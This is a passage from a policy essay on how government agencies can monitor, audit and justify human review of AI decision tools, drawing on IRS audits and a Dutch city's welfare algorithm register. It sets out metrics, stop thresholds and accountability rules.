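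The volume of comments is now a problem for this procedure. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number, many written by AI. If the agency sorts comments with a language model, it may miss the one that identifies a fatal flaw. The agency would do better to invite comments from named groups, such as benefit recipients' councils and legal aid offices, and answer theirs individually, while still accepting comments from everyone else.

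A regulator can compare agencies. If two counties use the same tool and one reports twice the other's detection rate, the regulator can find out why. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical, because agencies' main duties under the EU's AI Act have not yet begun, and Britain's information regulator let the Home Office withhold details of how it evaluated its asylum tools.

None of these bodies has both full access and real independence, so a sensible rule would have them work in sequence. Internal staff would assemble the evidence, an outside expert whom the agency did not choose would check the test, and the council or regulator would decide after reading the expert's report.

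### What to watch after launch

The test used for approval goes out of date, and Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can change over time. The obvious measures to monitor are results on seeded cases, time per case, overrides, appeals and changes in the system's accuracy, but any of them can look good while the review is failing.

The agency first needs to know that its figures are reliable. The IRS collects data on its chatbots' performance, but *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that its inspector general found the data so flawed that they limited the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots were working.

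Seeded cases most directly measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they become less reliable if the agency keeps using the same ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the planted errors may come from an old version of the software that made different mistakes. The agency should therefore replace some of the seeded cases every few months with new ones containing errors that experts have found in recent decisions.

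Agencies can easily record time per case, but the figure is easy to misread. An average of 15 minutes could mean that every file gets 15 minutes, or that half get 2 minutes and half get 28. The recorded time can also include an officer's lunch break if the file stays open on the screen. The share of cases that officers finish faster than anyone could read the documents is more useful than the average, because officers cannot have fully checked those cases.

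Override rates prove little unless someone checks which overrides were right, and chance also distorts comparisons between individual reviewers. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a month and overrides 6% of them on average will make 12 overrides in a typical month, but chance alone will produce anything from about 5 to 19 in most months. In an office of 30 such reviewers, one or two will probably fall outside that range each month without having changed how they work. Managers who question them every time will teach staff to aim for the average. Comparing groups of applicants has the same weakness when one group is small, so the agency should combine several months of results and then have experts check a sample of each group's overrides.

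Few appeals may mean that people don't know they can appeal. Suppose a north office and a south office each wrongly refuse 100 people a year. In the north, 50 of them appeal, but only 5 do in the south, where the right to appeal appears on the fourth page of the letter. Judged by these appeals, the south looks ten times better, though both offices made the same number of mistakes. The share of appeals that succeed is also ambiguous, since a high figure may mean that the agency decides poorly or that only people with strong cases appeal. An agency can telephone a random sample of people it refused to ask whether they knew they could appeal, and have experts redecide some refusals that nobody appealed.

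An agency also learns nothing from appeals if each one is handled in isolation. Staff in the Dutch city told de Troya and colleagues that a complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. In its own assessment of Avola, the city recorded that it did not track error metrics. The researchers conclude that the city may never combine complaints in a way that would reveal a pattern, in which case nobody would ask the developer to correct the fault. They inferred this from documents, interviews and workshops rather than observing it.

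The system itself can drift, meaning that its accuracy changes as the cases or the software change. Agencies often watch for this by tracking the share of cases the system flags. But that share can stay at 8% while the system starts flagging the wrong people. Detecting that requires fresh cases with known answers, which may become scarce. According to FedScoop, IRS officials warned GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would conduct fewer audits and so produce less data for training the agency's models. Audits also show whether a model picked the right tax returns, so the IRS would know less about how well its models work.

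Green also warns that automation can weaken people's sense of responsibility for what they decide. No count, including the override rate, captures this, so confidential interviews are probably the best available check. A manager might learn from them that caseworkers have started to describe refusals as something the computer did.

### When to stop

A monitoring figure is useful only if the agency knows in advance what it will do when the figure gets worse. The benefits office in the earlier example had a system error rate (*e*) of 8% and a false override rate (*f*) of 3%. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the lowest detection rate (*h*) at which its review does not add errors:

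> Break-even *h* = *f*(1 − *e*) / *e* = 0.03 × 0.92 / 0.08 = 34.5%

Its reviewers catch 40% of errors, so 34.5% is a natural threshold. But the office also has to decide how long to collect results before acting. If it places 120 seeded errors a month, the measured rate will fall below the threshold by chance in about 11% of months. An office that paused after any such month would have about a 76% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

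Using three months of results, or 360 seeded errors, cuts that chance to about 7%. If the true rate fell to 30%, the office would still detect the drop about 97% of the time from the quarterly figure. The drawback is that a problem could go unnoticed for a quarter, during which 30 reviewers with 200 cases each a month decide 18,000 cases. To catch a sudden collapse, the office can add a lower limit for single months, such as 25%, which would almost never set off a false alarm. These figures assume that the seeded cases are independent, and the threshold has to change whenever the system's error rate or the false override rate does.

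The office can pause only part of a system's use. For example, if wrong refusals do the most harm, it can hold back refusals while it investigates and let approvals continue. It should end the system's use if a redesigned review fails a new test and the system cannot be justified without human review.

Agencies face strong pressure not to apply a threshold. Someone still has to do the work, and an agency that has let experienced staff leave may no longer have people who can. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. An agency that similarly loses caseworkers could set a threshold it cannot follow. Sending a small share of cases to unaided staff also helps here, because it keeps some people in practice.

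The officials who would have to stop the system may also be the ones who promised its savings. They can dismiss a bad figure as noise, ask for another quarter of data or relabel the use, much as some American agencies dropped the high-impact label as their deadline approached. Amsterdam did stop its welfare model, but it was still running a pilot and could return to its old process. To counter these pressures, a rule can require the system to stop by default when the figure crosses the threshold, and to restart only if the body that approved it votes for this in public and gives reasons.

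### What auditors have found

Auditors are better placed than most outsiders to check an agency's case, because they can demand documents and interview staff. But their published findings so far mostly concern whether agencies have the right policies, inventories and records.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* is an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. Targeted News Service dates it to 24 September 2026. IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems. But only one of five cases had documents describing how staff had done the testing, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers agreed that better records would probably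 improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority.

The IRS accepted the recommendations and said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses it had already deployed "as of November 2026". Federal agencies were supposed to complete these assessments by 3 April or stop using the AI, so the IRS's date was about seven months after the deadline. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses, some without a risk assessment.

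Bracken reports no findings about human review. The auditors looked for evidence about data, and in four of the five cases they could establish only that staff said they had checked it. An agency that keeps no records of its data checks is unlikely to have good records of how often its staff catch a model's mistakes.

An earlier audit came closer to measuring performance. TIGTA (2025) set out to determine how effectively the IRS's AI models selected tax returns for examination in two of its divisions, and its title suggests that the IRS could use the results of those examinations. Using them makes sense because an examination shows whether the selected return had a problem. But the results leave out returns that nobody examined, which is the selective labels problem again. They also assess the models' choices, whereas a test of human review would check whether the employees who can reject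 a selected return reject the right ones.

GAO's March 2026 report on the IRS dealt mainly with the agency's skills, strategy and the quality of its AI inventory. The inventory omitted some uses. It also did not explain how each tool would benefit the agency, which is the most basic part of a justification. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI. According to Biometric Update's account of that report, agencies have struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation, partly because AI systems vary so widely. This finding concerns tests of the AI systems, not of the people who check them.

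Other inspectors general have focused on governance. Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department's critical AI systems did not fully meet security and governance requirements, and that the department had put adoption ahead of security controls. An agency could correct all of these faults without learning whether its reviewers catch errors.

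Auditors have good reasons to start with paperwork. It is quick to check, and the rules require it but do not require agencies to test human review. But an auditor could test the review directly with a few hundred files. In the benefits example, reviewers accept 9,404 of 10,000 outputs and override 596. The auditor draws 300 accepted outputs and 200 overrides at random and has experts decide those cases from scratch. If 15 of the 300 accepted outputs are wrong, reviewers missed about 470 errors overall. If 107 of the 200 overrides were right, reviewers fixed about 320. Their detection rate is therefore about 40% (320 of 790 errors).

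A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Reviewing the files takes 250 hours of expert time, at half an hour per file. But the check would be enough to expose an agency that falsely claims its staff catch nearly everything, and it works even if the agency has never measured its own reviewers.

### What public registers disclose

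Some governments publish registers of their algorithms so that outsiders can examine them. De Troya and colleagues tested how much one Dutch city's register reveals. It lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which turns the written rules on welfare into a series of automated steps. The researchers asked city staff, ombudsman's staff and people from civil society groups to start from Avola's entry and map how the city governs the tool. Only eight people took part, and the study covers one tool in one city, so it shows what a register can leave out but not what most registers leave out.

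The entry stresses that Avola supports caseworkers and that they make the final decision, but it does not describe the conditions in which they decide. One participant from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers may be short of time, and that anyone who departs from Avola's recommendation may have to write a report for quality assurance staff to check. If only disagreement creates extra work, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree. Readers cannot tell from the register whether caseworkers face these conditions.

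The entry also records that the city completed two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but gives only the word "Yes" for each. Participants could not tell who had taken part in the assessments, when the city had done them or whether they still applied to the current software. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. However, the city had answered the question about error metrics by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city also mentioned "legal tests" before launch without describing them.

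That answer may be true, since Avola applies fixed rules that legal experts validate. But outdated records could still lead it to a wrong result, which the caseworker would have to notice. A city that has not counted these errors cannot show that its caseworkers notice them.

The Rotterdam Court of Auditors, which the Dutch study cites, concluded in 2024 that it was unclear who Rotterdam's register was for. Registers tend to contain too little information for experts and too much jargon for everyone else. One remedy is to write them mainly for ombudsmen, journalists and advocates, who can act on what they learn. Other research cited in the study found that registers have a "disciplinary effect", because officials have to find out which algorithms they use and what could go wrong in order to fill in an entry.

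According to GAO, 65 of the 126 active uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025 were not reported publicly because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research. Tax agencies have reason to hide how they select returns, since evaders could exploit the details, but that doesn't justify hiding how often staff correct the system's mistakes. A register could give the detection rate, the false override rate, the usual time per case, and the date and software version of the last test without helping anyone cheat. If the agency has no such figures, it should enter "not tested".

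### Courts, appeals and who answers

Someone who loses a benefit may want the record of their own case, including what the system produced and what the reviewer looked at. They may also want the agency's justification for the system, including its evidence that human review works. Appeals usually concern the individual decision, so a tribunal can correct a wrong result without asking whether reviewers miss the same error in thousands of other files.

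Even the individual record may be incomplete. The IRS is piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other models have flagged a return. The agent would "build a case" and a person would decide, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill. Thornhill asks what records the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out. If the agent opens 40 documents and cites six, the taxpayer needs the list of all 40, because the one that explains an odd payment may be among the 34 it didn't cite.

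Getting the justification is harder. In the Dutch city, people can file a freedom of information request, but participants thought journalists and advocates were more likely to manage one than someone who has just lost their income. The ombudsman can investigate and the city must cooperate, but the city can hand over only the records it has. De Troya and colleagues point out that a lawsuit would face the same obstacle, because the city's documents contain no error figures to use as evidence. In the United States, M-25-21 gives the public no right to demand a missing assessment.

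A duty to justify could solve much of this by making publication a condition of use, so that nobody would have to sue to obtain the evidence. The law could also let a tribunal set aside an adverse decision if the agency had no current justification for the system at the time. The claimant would not have to prove that the system was at fault. Agencies would object that this would also help people whose claims were correctly refused. The tribunal could meet that objection by sending the case back for staff to decide without the system, so a person with a weak claim would get a new decision rather than a payment.

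Publishing the justification also makes it clearer who should answer when review fails. Green argues that it moves the debate from whether the reviewer was careful enough to whether the agency should have adopted the system. The reviewer can still be at fault. Suppose tests showed that officers given 15 minutes per file usually notice a missing payslip. An officer who had 15 minutes but approved a refusal without opening the file should have to explain why. If the tests instead showed that most officers miss the error, or if the agency never ran any tests, the official who approved the system should have to explain that decision.
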